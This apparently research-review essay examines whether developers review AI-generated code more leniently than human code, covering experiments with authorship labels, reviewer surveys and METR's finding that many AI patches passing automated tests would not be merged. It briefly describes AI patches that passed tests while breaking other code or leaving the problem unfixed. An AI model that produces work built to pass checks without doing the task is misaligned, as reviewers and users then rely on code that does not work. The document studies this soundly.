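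People can apparently favor a piece of work without claiming to have made it, perhaps because they chose it or hope to gain from it. The makers in the art contest gave their own pictures much higher scores than others did, but they were less willing than other entrants to call themselves authors of those pictures, by 0.85 points on a seven-point scale. Lima and colleagues suggest that users may realize that authorship brings liability as well as benefits.

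### Overconfidence in AI-assisted work

Overconfidence can look like leniency. *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022) describes an early experiment in which 47 people, mostly students, were asked to solve five short programming tasks that involved security risks. Thirty-three could use an assistant based on Codex, an OpenAI model now long out of date, and 14 could not. Everyone could search the web. The table shows how many in each group wrote a fully secure solution.

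| Task | With AI assistant | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt a text | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message | 3% | 21% |
| Open files only from one folder | 12% | 29% |
| Add an entry to a database | 36% | 50% |
| Write a number with commas | 21% | 14% |

People with the assistant did worse on four of the five tasks, but on all five they were, on average, more confident that their answers were secure. Those who trusted the assistant most had often done worst. On the folder task, participants with insecure solutions rated their trust in the AI to write secure code at 4.0 on average, compared with 1.5 for participants with secure ones.

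The difference in security is uncertain because the comparison group had only 14 people. After Perry and colleagues accounted for participants' experience and corrected for testing several tasks, none of the differences on individual tasks was statistically significant. The difference across all tasks was just short of significance (p = 0.056). Current models also write far better code than Codex did, so the percentages are weak evidence about code quality today.

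Overconfidence has appeared with newer models and in other kinds of work. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) had 246 people use ChatGPT to solve 20 logic problems from the US law school admission test. The participants got about 13 right, three more than people in an earlier study without AI, but thought they had got about 17 right. The same pattern appeared in a second experiment, in which 452 people could earn a bonus for accurate self-assessment. People with more technical knowledge of AI were more confident and less accurate about their own performance. People often overrate themselves without AI too, so AI may not have caused all of the four-point error.

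Checking the work may not correct this confidence. In *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026), scientists described how they had checked code from an AI assistant. They mentioned running the code in just over half of the accounts, automated tests in 3% and review by another person in 2%. Their confidence in their checking was not reliably related to the checks they reported. It depended more on their trust in the tool and in their own ability to do the task alone. *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides, 2026) also found that students' confidence was a poor guide to what they had learned with a language model.

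In *The LLM Fallacy*, Kim, Yu and Yi (2026) propose that people mistake AI-assisted work for proof of their own ability. If they are right, finding a fault in AI-assisted code gives users a reason to think less of their own skill, so they may prefer not to look for one. The paper develops its proposal from earlier research and does not test it in an experiment.

Someone who wrongly believes their code is secure has missed a fault, however, rather than lowered their standard. One of Perry and colleagues' participants came closer to knowingly lowering their standard by putting off a check. Unsure whether a key had to be a prime number, this person decided, "I will test this later but I'll trust my AI for now." Nobody in these experiments judged a colleague's code, so the experiments can't show whether people would have put off the same check if a person had written the code.

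### Expecting little from a model

Low expectations could explain why the developer in the opening example called the model's code great work. Suppose the developer would give the code 6 out of 10 whoever wrote it. They would be pleased if they had expected a 4 from the model, but disappointed if they had expected an 8 from a colleague. The developer may therefore have meant that the code was great work for a model.

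Many programmers expect faults in AI-generated code. *Vibe Coding in Practice* (2025) reviews blog posts and other informal writing about vibe coding, in which people describe the program they want and let a model write most of the code. Of 114 remarks about code quality, 78 called the code fast but flawed and only three called it clean and high-quality. Programmers kept flawed code as long as it worked, accepting the flaws in exchange for speed and knowing they would have to deal with them later. Participants in a survey, *From Prompting to Verification* (2026), also thought AI-generated code suited demonstrations better than finished products, and their programming experience made little difference to this opinion.

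Accepting known faults is close to the claimed leniency. But neither source compares generated code with a colleague's, and reviewers are usually lenient with a colleague's quick prototype too. If a demonstration only has to run once, they can reasonably ignore faults that would matter in a finished product.

People also seem to regard AI as weaker competition. Reich and Teeny found that people were more confident in their own creative ability after seeing jokes, stories or art they believed AI had made than after seeing work they believed a human peer had made. This suggests that people expect less of work labelled as AI-made, at least for creative work, but it doesn't show that they are happier with work that meets those lower expectations.

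If people expected little of AI and judged its work by how far it exceeded their expectations, an AI label should have raised ratings in the experiments on writing. The label usually lowered ratings or made no difference, which makes that explanation less likely. In Nahar and colleagues' experiment, people rated faulty arguments lower when they thought AI had written them. Low expectations can evidently lower ratings, because a reader who expects weak work may look for weaknesses. However, the readers in those experiments did not need the text for anything, and a developer who needs working code may be more grateful for something that half works.

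Low expectations of AI also seem to conflict with the evidence that people expect machines to be perfect. Part of the conflict may come from the word "expect," which can mean "predict" or "demand." A patient may predict that a diagnostic program will make mistakes and still demand that it make none. People's predictions affect how pleased they are with a result, and their demands affect whether they accept it. A developer who predicted bad code from a model could therefore be delighted with what it wrote and still refuse to merge it.

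### Why low expectations call for stricter review

A reviewer who expects more faults from a model has a reason to be stricter with it. Let q be the share of submitted changes that are faulty, and let H and F again be the reviewer's approval rates for sound and faulty changes. Then

share of approved changes that are faulty = qF / [qF + (1 − q)H]

Suppose a reviewer approves 80% of sound changes and 30% of faulty ones, whoever wrote them. If 10% of a colleague's changes are faulty, about 4% of the colleague's approved changes will be faulty. If 30% of a model's changes are faulty, about 14% of its approved changes will be. This difference arises even though the reviewer applies the same standard to both, and a reviewer who relaxes that standard because "it's only a model" would make it larger.

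A model can write another version in seconds, which can hide this problem because a fault may seem like a minor flaw in a draft rather than a reason to reject the work. Suppose each new version has the same 30% chance of being faulty, and the reviewer keeps asking until one looks good enough. The approved version will contain a fault 14% of the time, whether it was the first attempt or the tenth, because each attempt can produce a bad version that the reviewer fails to catch. Retrying helps only if the user tells the model what to fix, or checks the new version better than the last one.

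### Patience with a chatbot

In Product Picnic, Samsonov attributes much of people's patience with language models to the chat window. Samsonov relates this to the ELIZA effect, named after a 1960s chatbot, in which people credit a program with understanding because it talks like a person. Samsonov argues that without the conversation, a language model would be ordinary software, which people would not forgive for failing so often.

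By contrast, in Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi's experiments on companies' mistakes, consumers forgave an algorithm's error less readily when the algorithm seemed human. Those consumers were judging a brand after a harmful mistake and were not talking to the algorithm themselves, so their reactions may not apply to a long chat. An experiment could test Samsonov's explanation directly by giving people the same faulty code from a chatbot that talks like a person and from a plain form with a button.

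Samsonov also asks whether the cause is flattery from the model or the halo effect, in which one good quality makes a person think better of something's other qualities. Another suggestion is that people mistake speed for quality. Speed is still a real advantage, and a developer who gets a rough version in one minute instead of one day may reasonably accept more repairs, as long as someone makes them.

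Patience with a model also differs from leniency toward its work. Samsonov may be right that people would lose patience with a delivery team much sooner than with a chatbot, but someone who asks a chatbot for ten versions has turned down nine of them and may be quite strict about the result. However, according to Aalto University, most participants in Fernandes and colleagues' experiments rarely prompted ChatGPT more than once per problem. They were solving test questions for pay and might have been more persistent with their own work.

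### From "it is coming anyway" to accepting faults

Another explanation, from critics of the AI industry, is that people stop objecting to faults because they have heard that AI is unavoidable. In *The sound of inevitability*, Renner applies Shoshana Zuboff's term "inevitabilism", from *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*, to language models. People who hold this view treat the future they predict as certain, so preparing for it seems the only sensible response. Renner quotes the AI researcher Andrew Ng's line that "AI is the new electricity" as an example. Once people accept that this future is certain, they discuss how to adapt to it and no longer ask whether they want it, and anyone who does ask seems to be ignoring reality.

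The programmer Steven Wittens makes a similar argument about software in his 2026 essay *The L in "LLM" Stands for Lying*. He calls inevitability a "frame" that people should question, and points to video games as a market where customers have done so. Players objected to unlabeled AI-generated content, and several studios apologized and removed it. Wittens thinks players succeeded because they can easily buy a different game. Employees have less choice when their company picks their coding agent.

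Describing AI as inevitable is common in politics as well. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) describes earlier research by Bareis and Katzenbach, who found that policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany all present AI as inevitable and disruptive. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) analyzes US Senate hearings on AI from 2023 and 2024, where William Dally of the chipmaker Nvidia told senators that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle." Other industry witnesses also described AI's development as unstoppable, and Senator Richard Blumenthal argued that pausing it was not feasible.

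Blumenthal's conclusion concerns laws, and neither Renner nor Wittens claims that believing AI is inevitable makes people overlook bugs. That belief would lead to a lenient code review only if the reviewer reasoned roughly that refusing to use AI is pointless because it will spread anyway, and that rejecting faulty work is pointless because anyone who uses AI has to live with its faults.

People need not accept AI's mistakes just because they think AI is inevitable. Developers whose company requires them to use a coding agent can still send back code that charges customers twice. Even if every model makes mistakes, no particular mistake has to reach customers. Samsonov describes people who treat the warning that AI can make mistakes as an excuse for those mistakes. People do not have to reason this way explicitly. They may grow fonder of whatever they think they can't avoid.

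### Making peace with what seems certain

Kay, Jimenez and Jost studied that tendency in politics in *Sour grapes, sweet lemons, and the anticipatory rationalization* (2002). They surveyed 288 people shortly before the 2000 US presidential election between George W. Bush and Al Gore, varying how likely each candidate seemed to win and asking how desirable each result would be. Democrats and Republicans found a candidate's victory more desirable when it seemed more likely, even if they supported the other side. Only people who cared about the outcome adjusted their judgments this way.

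People can also react in the opposite way, resisting a restriction on their freedom and valuing what they are about to lose even more. The reaction seems to depend partly on certainty. People tend to accept a restriction that will definitely take effect and resist one that might still fail. If this applies to AI, telling developers that it will probably take over their work could make them judge its code more harshly, and only those who consider the matter settled would become more forgiving. Samsonov's users could then have been lenient and Silva's reviewers strict because they had different beliefs about whether they still had a choice.

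People may also find a change easier to accept once it takes effect. *Inaugurating Rationalization* (Laurin, 2018) reports three field studies of attitudes just before and just after a change: a ban on plastic water bottles in San Francisco, a smoking ban in Ontario, and Donald Trump's presidency in the United States. In each case, people rationalized the new situation, playing up its advantages and playing down its disadvantages, more in the days after it began than in the days before, although they had known for some time that it was coming. By analogy, developers might be more inclined to play down a coding agent's faults after their company introduces it than they were when the company announced the plan.

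Code review differs from these cases because a reviewer can reject a pull request and is responsible for the decision. Kay and colleagues studied outcomes that their participants were not responsible for, and a single voter can do almost nothing about who becomes president. People might come to accept coding agents in general and still feel free to reject what an agent produces. These studies also measured opinions about a whole policy or election result, not whether people had overlooked a particular defect.

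No known experiment varies how inevitable AI seems and then measures how people judge its work, so the link between inevitability and leniency remains conjecture. A large experiment does suggest that stories about AI can shift what people want done about it. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Participants read a fictional politician's optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement about the economic effects of AI and automation, or no statement. The optimistic statement lowered the share who wanted politicians to intervene by 2.6 percentage points, and the pessimistic one raised it by 6.7 points. But the statements differed in whether the effects would be good or bad, not in whether anyone could prevent them, and participants did not rate any work made by AI.

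A proper test would hold the outlook constant and vary only how certain adoption seems. Some developers would read that their company had permanently adopted a coding agent, and others that it would decide after a trial. Both groups would then review the double-charging payment code, labeled as either an agent's or a colleague's. If believing that AI is inevitable makes people more lenient toward it, the developers who think the decision is final should approve the code more often than the others, but only when it is labeled as the agent's.

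### Expecting better models

Some people are patient with AI because they reasonably expect it to improve. PsyPost reports on a US survey experiment by Kreps and colleagues about people who support AI technologies without fully trusting them. Their support was explained partly by optimism that future versions would be more trustworthy, and also by fear of missing out and the belief that the benefits outweigh the risks. Models have improved quickly, and a team that learns to use a mediocre one now may be better prepared for a good one later. A company can likewise accept mistakes from a new employee whom it expects to improve.

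That forecast can justify adopting the tool, but not approving faulty work. If the developer merges the payment code now, customers will pay twice, however good next year's model is. Similarly, a company that hires a promising beginner still rejects the beginner's broken code.

The expected improvement matters to a piece of work only if someone will replace that work before it can do harm. For example, a team may keep a rough prototype because it plans to have a newer model rewrite the program before any customer uses it. The fault is then temporary, provided that the rewrite happens and someone checks it for the double charge.

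## Experiments with authorship labels on code

Six controlled experiments varied what people knew or believed about the source of a piece of code. None found reliable evidence that people judge code more leniently because they think AI wrote it. Two found that people judged it more harshly, though one of these effects was small and doubtful. In another, people who knew that AI had written the code repaired more of its faults. An experiment with only ten students gave mixed results, and the two most recent, with 447 and 385 developers, detected no effect of the label.

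### Changes labeled as a machine's

The earliest experiments predate today's language models, so the "machine" in them was an automated repair tool, a program that searches for small changes that fix a bug. Huang, Leach and colleagues (2020), in *Biases and Differences in Code Review using Medical Imaging and Eye-Tracking*, had 37 computer science students review 60 small pull requests inside a brain scanner that also tracked their eyes. Before each pull request, the student saw a picture of its supposed author (a man, a woman or a computer) for five seconds. The student then had 25 seconds to read the change and accept or reject it. People had written all 60 changes, and two groups of students saw the same changes with different pictures.

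The students accepted 78.0% of the changes when the picture showed a computer, 79.7% when it showed a man and 84.4% when it showed a woman. Huang and colleagues report that people were 4% less likely to accept a machine's changes, but this figure compares the machine with the average for men and women:

(79.68% + 84.36%) / 2 − 78.03% = 3.99 percentage points

The acceptance rate for code labeled as machine-written was only 1.65 points lower than for code labeled as a man's. With about 570 decisions per label, a gap that small could easily be due to chance. The researchers' significance test covers all three labels together, so the result may reflect the high acceptance rate for code labeled as a woman's more than a bias against machines.

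After the scan, the researchers asked the students how the machine's changes compared with people's, although no machine had written any of the changes. The question invited students to look for a difference, but 23 remarks in their answers described the machine's changes as worse and only 8 described them as better.

Bertram, Hong and colleagues (2020), in *Trustworthiness Perceptions in Code Review*, came closer to finding leniency. They gave ten students six patches (small fixes) for a program that draws charts. Each patch carried the name of either jGenProg, a repair tool, or David Gilbert, a developer. The students rated patches with the tool's name higher in overall quality, but those with the developer's name higher in readability and style. They also said they would rather give a critical task to the tool than to a person.

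The students were also 8% less likely to accept the developer's patches, but this was a difference of only two or three decisions out of 30 under each label, and it was not statistically significant. They spent more time looking at the code itself when they thought a person had written it, and more time looking at the tests when they thought the tool had.

Bertram and colleagues suggest that the students' youth and inexperience may have influenced their good opinion of the tool. They cite a study by Ryan and colleagues in which inexperienced programmers trusted automated repairs more than human ones, while experts were less willing to accept the automated ones. If the same is true of language models, leniency should be more common among beginners, but an experiment with ten students can't establish that.

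### Repairing code from Copilot

Knowing that AI wrote some code can make people check it more carefully. In *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave 28 people, most of them students, three Java programs with code generated by GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. The code contained 12 known bugs, and participants had 20 minutes per program to find and fix them. The researchers told half the participants that Copilot had written the code and told the other half nothing about its source. Afterward, 11 of the 14 people in the second group said they had not realized a language model had written it.

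The informed group fixed 57.7% of the bugs, compared with 44.6% for the other group. The informed group did better on eight bugs, equally well on three and worse on one. They also reported more effort and spent longer looking at the code. Fixing a bug usually requires finding it first, so the extra effort may have helped them detect faults rather than just making them more suspicious.

But the informed group used Copilot about 11 times per program while making repairs, compared with about 6 times for the other group. The difference was not significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.093), but Copilot's suggestions, rather than closer checking, may have fixed the additional bugs.

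No participant in this experiment saw code labeled as human-written, so the experiment can't show whether they would have tried just as hard with a colleague's code. They also knew their job was to repair the code, whereas a reviewer normally doesn't know whether a pull request contains a bug. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) uses the experiment as its main evidence for telling reviewers when AI has written code, but notes that the participants worked on short pieces of code in a laboratory.

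### Rating an engineer who used AI

Gai, Hou and Tu found the clearest penalty for using AI in an experiment at a large Chinese technology company. *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work* (Acar, Gai and colleagues, 2025) reports that 1,026 engineers evaluated the same Python code, which another engineer had supposedly written either with or without AI assistance. They rated the author's competence 9% lower, on average, when they believed the author had used AI.

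The researchers registered the experiment in advance and also varied the supposed author's gender, according to Dataconomy's *Fear of judgment deters women from AI tools* (2025). LeadDev's *Are you paying the AI competence penalty?* (2025) reports that the competence penalty was 6% for men and 13% for women.

Only 41% of engineers at this company had ever used its AI coding tool after a year of promotion, although it came installed on every work computer, according to HR Reporter's *‘Competence penalty’*. Almost all of the penalty came from reviewers who had not adopted AI. Measured in standard deviations (Cohen's d), the penalty was −0.46 among these reviewers, −0.02 among those who used AI, and −0.31 overall.

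The penalty among non-users does not prove that using AI makes reviewers fairer, because the engineers chose whether to use the tool. Those who disapproved of AI may have both avoided it and thought less of anyone who used it. The 9% refers to the engineer's competence, not the quality of the code. Like the professors and designers in Schilke and Reimann's experiments, an engineer can lose people's respect by using AI even if no one finds fault with the work.

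### Reviewers who already use AI

A study at Microsoft, where nearly all the reviewers used AI themselves, found no penalty for disclosing AI use. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026), 447 of the company's software engineers each reviewed four pieces of code. One piece contained four seeded faults, two contained two each, and the fourth, a tic-tac-toe program that AI had generated, contained none.

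Each piece of code had a different fictional author, either a beginner ("Level 1 Engineer") or a senior colleague ("Principal Engineer"). The commit message, the author's short description of the change, included either "AI was used to assist with code generation" or "No AI was used in generating the code." The researchers assigned the authors and AI labels at random.

After each review, participants rated the code and its author. The AI label had no detectable effect on their ratings of the author's competence, which changed by −0.034 on a combined scale (95% confidence interval −0.130 to 0.061). It also had no detectable effect on their ratings of the code, how many comments they wrote or whether they would recommend hiring the author.

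Butler and colleagues conclude that their interval rules out a penalty as large as the one at the Chinese company, which they estimate would be −0.28 on their scale. That estimate may overstate the earlier penalty. They report their own result of −0.034 as a d of −0.07, and at that ratio the earlier penalty would be about −0.15, still just outside the interval.

The three pieces of code with deliberately added faults provide the most useful test of the claim about leniency. Their ratings were 0.019 higher with the AI label (p = 0.734), which implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.09 to 0.13. The experiment therefore found no sign that the label made people more lenient toward faulty code, and any such effect is probably small.

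The participants never had to approve or reject the code, and the researchers counted comments rather than the seeded faults each reviewer found, so they can't say whether the AI label affected how often reviewers accepted faulty code. Some reviewers wrote no comments, even on faulty code, and partway through the study the researchers began requiring at least one comment per review.

### Whether reviewers noticed the label

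Butler and colleagues did not ask participants whether they had noticed the sentence about AI, and a label can't affect people who don't notice it. The sentence had no icon or highlighting, but it took up much of a short commit message.

The researchers therefore searched the optional written feedback for mentions of AI and found them in 28 of 238 responses about AI-labeled code and 7 of 236 responses about the other code. At least some participants evidently read the label. But these counts don't measure how many people saw it, because participants left written feedback on only about a quarter of the reviews and could notice the label without mentioning it.

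If those who missed the label were unaffected by it, then

average effect = share who noticed × effect on those who noticed

If only 40% of people noticed the label, dividing both ends of the confidence interval by 0.4 gives a range of about −0.33 to 0.15 for them. That range would include a penalty as large as the one at the Chinese company, even by Butler and colleagues' own conversion, and it would also include greater leniency than the original interval does. If nearly everyone noticed, the original interval is about right.

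Asking participants might not have settled the matter. Butler and colleagues cite an eye-tracking study in which every participant looked at the profile pictures on pull requests, but only 2% reported doing so. When they asked their own participants for the author's job level, only 48.1% of the answers matched the title on the screen, apparently because many participants gave the level they thought the author deserved. Eye tracking, or a clearer question after the last review, would have been a better check.

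### A senior title raises ratings

For the same code, a senior job title raised ratings of the author's competence by 0.178 and ratings of the code by 0.148. Reviewers found the code lower in quality, less readable and less secure when a junior engineer had supposedly written it. Senior reviewers did not favor senior authors noticeably more than other reviewers did.

The author's title was easier to notice than the AI label, which makes the two effects hard to compare. The title appeared next to the author's name and photo at the top of the page and stayed there as the reviewer scrolled. After every review, participants first had to give the author's level, which reminded them to pay attention to it. They got no questions about AI until they had finished all four reviews.

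The author's title affected reviewers' opinions more clearly than their actions. It had no detectable effect on how many comments they wrote or whether they would recommend hiring the author. Reviewers may think less of a junior colleague's code without treating it more strictly, though the number of comments doesn't measure how harsh the comments were.

Butler and colleagues discuss a study by Yabesi and colleagues that found no effect of seniority on ratings of code quality, although reviewers spent different amounts of time on the code depending on who had supposedly written it. The reviewers were university students with little professional experience. Butler and colleagues suggest that professionals rely more on titles because they work in a hierarchy every day.

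The bias might also explain part of a difference at Google. In an analysis of more than two million code reviews there, the odds that a senior engineer would meet strong resistance from reviewers were 0.38 times those for a junior engineer. Butler and colleagues convert this odds ratio into standard deviations to compare it with their own result:

d = ln(0.38) × √3 / π ≈ −0.53

In their experiment, the title's effect on competence ratings was 0.178, about a third of that size. By this estimate, bias could account for a third of the difference at Google, and better code or different tasks could account for the rest. The researchers call this an order-of-magnitude estimate because resistance to a real change differs from a rating in an experiment.

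A developer who is gentler with a model than with a beginner may therefore be biased against juniors rather than lenient toward AI.

### Accepting a wrong correction

The experiment closest to the claim about leniency directly measured how often reviewers accepted incorrect revisions. Singh, Sovrano and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Complexity and Provenance on Code Review Decisions*, asked 385 people to review a code change and decide whether to accept a proposed revision to it. The revisions were either correct or incorrect and were labelled as proposed by either a person or an AI. The code was either simple or complex.

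A revision here is a specific edit that someone suggests in response to a reviewer's comment. For example, a reviewer might point out that the payment code could charge a customer twice. Someone then suggests a line that checks for an earlier payment but searches under the wrong order number. On GitHub, other people can accept such a suggestion with one click, which makes it easy to approve a correction that doesn't work.

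Singh and colleagues call it "over-compliance" when a reviewer accepts an incorrect revision and "under-compliance" when a reviewer rejects a correct one. They found no statistically supported effect of the label on reviewers' decisions.

This result counts against a large amount of leniency, but a small amount could have escaped detection. Suppose half of the participants judged an incorrect revision and the two labels were equally common among them. About 96 people would then have judged an incorrect revision under each label. If around half of them accepted it, the 95% margin of error for the difference between the labels would be

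1.96 × √(0.25/96 + 0.25/96) ≈ 0.14

or 14 percentage points. An experiment of that size could easily miss a rise in false acceptances from 45% to 50%, which would matter to a team that reviews thousands of changes.

Reviewers accepted incorrect revisions significantly more often when the code was complex. The researchers had expected complex code to demand more effort from reviewers and leave them less certain, so that they would rely more on shortcuts and on any suggestion available. They found no statistical support for the idea that the effect of complexity depended on the label.

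If reviewers also accepted more of the correct revisions to complex code, they had probably lowered their standard rather than become worse at spotting faults. Either way, an AI agent that submits more complicated changes than people do could get more faults past reviewers, even if they treat AI and human code alike.

### Why the results differ

*Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) compares several of these experiments and concludes that the evidence on labels is mixed and depends on the task and on what the researchers measured. The table shows how much the experiments vary.

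| Experiment | Participants | AI or machine label | Main measure | Effect of the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | 37 students | Automated repair tool | Accept or reject | Slightly fewer acceptances |
| Bertram and colleagues | 10 students | Automated repair tool | Ratings, accept or reject | Mixed ratings, no clear effect on acceptance |
| Tang and colleagues | 28 people, mostly students | Code by Copilot, compared with no label | Bugs fixed | More bugs fixed |
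| Gai, Hou and Tu | 1,026 engineers | Engineer who used AI | Author's competence | 9% lower |
| Butler and colleagues | 447 engineers | Engineer who used AI | Ratings of code and author | None detected |
| Singh and colleagues | 385 developers | Revision by AI | Accept or reject | None detected |

Familiarity with AI is the best explanation for the difference between the two experiments on engineers who used AI. At Microsoft, only 2.2% of participants never used AI to write code. If they had reacted like the users and non-users at the Chinese company, the average penalty would have been

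0.022 × (−0.46) + 0.978 × (−0.02) ≈ −0.03

This effect size is close to the d of −0.07 that Butler and colleagues found. The match doesn't prove the explanation, because the companies also differ in country and culture, and the engineers at Microsoft may have overlooked the label. But it fits the experiments on writing, where the machine learning experts did not mark down text they knew came from a model.

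The experiment at Microsoft found no penalty. Each participant saw both code labelled as written with AI and code labelled as written without it. In the experiments on writing, the penalty was often larger when people could compare the two, which is another reason to expect a stronger penalty at Microsoft. Its absence makes familiarity a more plausible explanation. But participants who saw both labels could also have guessed what the researchers were studying and taken care to treat both kinds of code equally.

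The experiments also differ in how much of the work they credited to AI. The repair tool in the early experiments worked alone, while the engineers at Microsoft remained responsible for code that AI had helped them write. Butler and colleagues suggest that this may be why they found no penalty. But the engineers at the Chinese company had also used AI only as a tool, and they still received a penalty. AI-labeled work can therefore be penalized even when AI only assisted, at least by reviewers who don't use AI.

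Butler and colleagues say their data do not reproduce the pattern Schilke and Reimann describe, in which people trust an AI agent more than a person who discloses using AI. But none of their code was presented as written by an agent alone, so they could not test that comparison. They also wrote their label before coding agents began adding a standard line to commit messages that names the agent as a co-author. Reviewers might react differently to that line.

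The effect of an AI label may also depend on whether people judge the author or the code. This could explain why the largest penalty was in ratings of an author's competence, while Singh and colleagues found no effect on decisions about code. It can't explain the results at Microsoft, where the label didn't affect ratings of the author or the code.

None of the participants in these experiments had asked an AI for the code they judged, so their position resembled that of someone reviewing an agent's pull request. The experiments give little reason to expect such reviewers to be very lenient, but they are weaker evidence about the people Samsonov describes, who judge the answers to their own prompts.

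## How developers review generated code in practice

Most developers say they are stricter with AI-written pull requests than with human-written ones. But during 2025, people who regularly reviewed coding agents' work approved more of it as they gained experience, and developers merged many agent pull requests with no recorded human review. This may reflect looser standards, better agents, or both.

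### What reviewers say they do

In a survey published in October 2026, Rahman and colleagues asked 239 software practitioners in 31 countries the same questions about pull requests written by people and those generated mainly by AI. Most respondents had experience with both, and 78.2% had reviewed at least ten AI-written pull requests.

Before inspecting the code, 52.7% of respondents had high or very high trust that a human-written pull request was correct, compared with 15.5% for an AI-written one. Individually, 64.9% trusted the AI-written pull request less than the human-written one, 24.3% trusted both equally, and 10.9% trusted the AI-written one more.

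Respondents were also stricter about approving AI-written code. They considered a change with one part that was probably fine but that they could not verify in time. For human-written code, 19.4% would block the change until someone resolved the doubt, and 19.8% would approve it with a note about the doubt. For AI-written code, 43.9% would block it and only 5.5% would approve it with a note. Overall, 61.1% said they required more evidence for AI-written code, and 11.3% said they required less. In signal detection terms, most respondents described a higher criterion for AI-written code. Silva complains about this stricter standard, and Samsonov describes the opposite.

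Respondents also wanted different evidence before approving AI-written code. For human-written code, the most common reason to approve was that tests covered the risky behavior, which 41.0% chose. For AI-written code, only 23.8% chose that reason, while 55.2% wanted to reason through the critical cases themselves. They were more likely to run or inspect tests when AI had written the code, but less willing to approve it on passing tests alone. That caution makes sense if the model also wrote the tests.

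Other habits differed little between AI-written and human-written code. For both, respondents used about three methods to check difficult logic, and nearly half would stop a review over missing or weak tests. But 29.3% would stop reviewing AI-written code if nobody clearly took responsibility for it, twice the share for human-written code.

### Changes that pass their tests

*Who Pays the Review Cost?* appears to cover other questions from the same survey, since the number of participants, their countries and the ethics approval are identical. It therefore adds detail but no independent confirmation. Respondents rated how likely they would be to accept a change without further explanation if it had passed its automated tests. The table shows how many were likely or very likely to accept it, and how many rated the AI-written version lower or higher than the human-written one.

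| Type of change | Would accept, human-written | Would accept, AI-written | Rated AI lower | Rated AI higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk cleanup | 86.2% | 73.6% | 40.2% | 10.0% |
| Documentation | 85.4% | 66.9% | 50.2% | 13.8% |
| Additional tests | 79.5% | 61.5% | 33.9% | 16.3% |
| Reorganized code, same behavior | 52.3% | 19.7% | 61.1% | 8.8% |
| Performance | 23.0% | 12.1% | 54.0% | 9.6% |
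| Operations that run at the same time | 12.1% | 11.3% | 49.0% | 6.3% |
| Login and security | 8.4% | 5.4% | 17.2% | 4.6% |
| Complex new feature | 11.7% | 7.5% | 39.7% | 7.5% |

The gap is largest for reorganized code, whose author promises that it still behaves as before. Tests can easily miss a small change in behavior, so the reviewer has to trust that promise. In the last three rows, few people would accept the change whoever wrote it, which leaves little room for a gap. The double-charging payment code would probably belong in one of those rows, since hardly any of these reviewers say they would approve it without an explanation.

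Of the 195 respondents who gave a usable description of how they communicate, 27.7% said they were more direct, or did less teaching, when AI had written the code. One wrote, "AI reviews are purely transactional. I can be totally blunt." This is the reverse of the opening example, in which the developer was friendly to the model and would have been sharp with a colleague. But these respondents were describing pull requests that other people had submitted, which the respondents had mostly not asked for.

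Developers who write publicly about code review describe both attitudes. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) used a language model to sort passages from a sample of 3,100 articles and Reddit threads. One writer warned that "polish can lower the reviewer's guard," and another read generated code line by line "like it's a puzzle." The sample can show which views exist but not how common they are among developers, because people with strong opinions write more.

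### Why the surveys may exaggerate

In both sets of survey results, the question about human-written code came before the one about AI-written code. Someone who has just said how they treat a colleague's change may take the second question as an invitation to say how AI is different. The researchers could have measured this effect by asking half of the respondents about AI first. Respondents also read in the introduction that the survey compared human and AI authorship, so some may have given the answers they thought the researchers expected.

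The wording of the question about changes that pass their tests may have widened the gap further, because the AI version put more emphasis on the need for a human explanation. For these reasons, the researchers treat the differences in the table as upper bounds on the effect of authorship.

Even without these problems, the answers would not measure a label effect, because respondents did not judge the same code twice. They may have pictured a tidy change from a teammate for the human-written code and a sprawling one from a stranger for the AI-generated code. In the same survey, 60.7% said that low-effort AI-generated pull requests from newcomers were at least a minor problem in their projects, and reviewers who expect more faults have good reason to ask for more evidence.

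People also don't always do what they say. The Greek teachers rated an algorithm below a colleague but left more of the algorithm's harsh marks uncorrected than the colleague's. A reviewer may believe they would block a doubtful change, then approve it when twenty more are waiting for review.

### Maintainers who were not told the source

Caution about generated code that passes its tests appears justified, at least for models from 2024 and 2025. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches, most of which had passed an automated grader. Five models wrote the patches to fix real past problems in those projects, taken from the SWE-bench Verified benchmark. METR concludes that the maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed.

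The maintainers were strict with people as well. METR also gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged years earlier, and they accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore measures each model against that figure. If maintainers accepted 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted score would be

34% / 68% = 50%

The estimate that maintainers would reject roughly half the patches already adjusts for how much maintainers disagree about any patch. Without that adjustment, the models would look worse.

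METR told the maintainers that some of the patches came from people, but not which ones. It does not claim that the maintainers couldn't guess. The human patches were already part of the projects, so a maintainer might have recognized them, and AI-written code often has a recognizable style. If maintainers spotted AI-written patches and marked them down for that reason, prejudice could account for part of the gap.

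The comparison also favored people because each model had a single attempt, while the human patches were finished versions, and human developers usually revise their work in response to feedback. METR warns against treating the result as a fair contest between people and AI. However, it did help the models by asking the maintainers to ignore missing tests.

Some rejections concerned style or a project's conventions. Others were for patches that had passed the tests but broke other code or did not fix the problem. Even an unbiased reviewer would have to reject those patches. METR would have needed a second group who saw the same patches with labels to find out whether an AI label would have made the maintainers more lenient or stricter.

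The figures are also out of date. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and METR notes that later models might do better. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the benchmark as increasingly contaminated, which usually means that models were trained on its problems or solutions.

### Approval rises with experience

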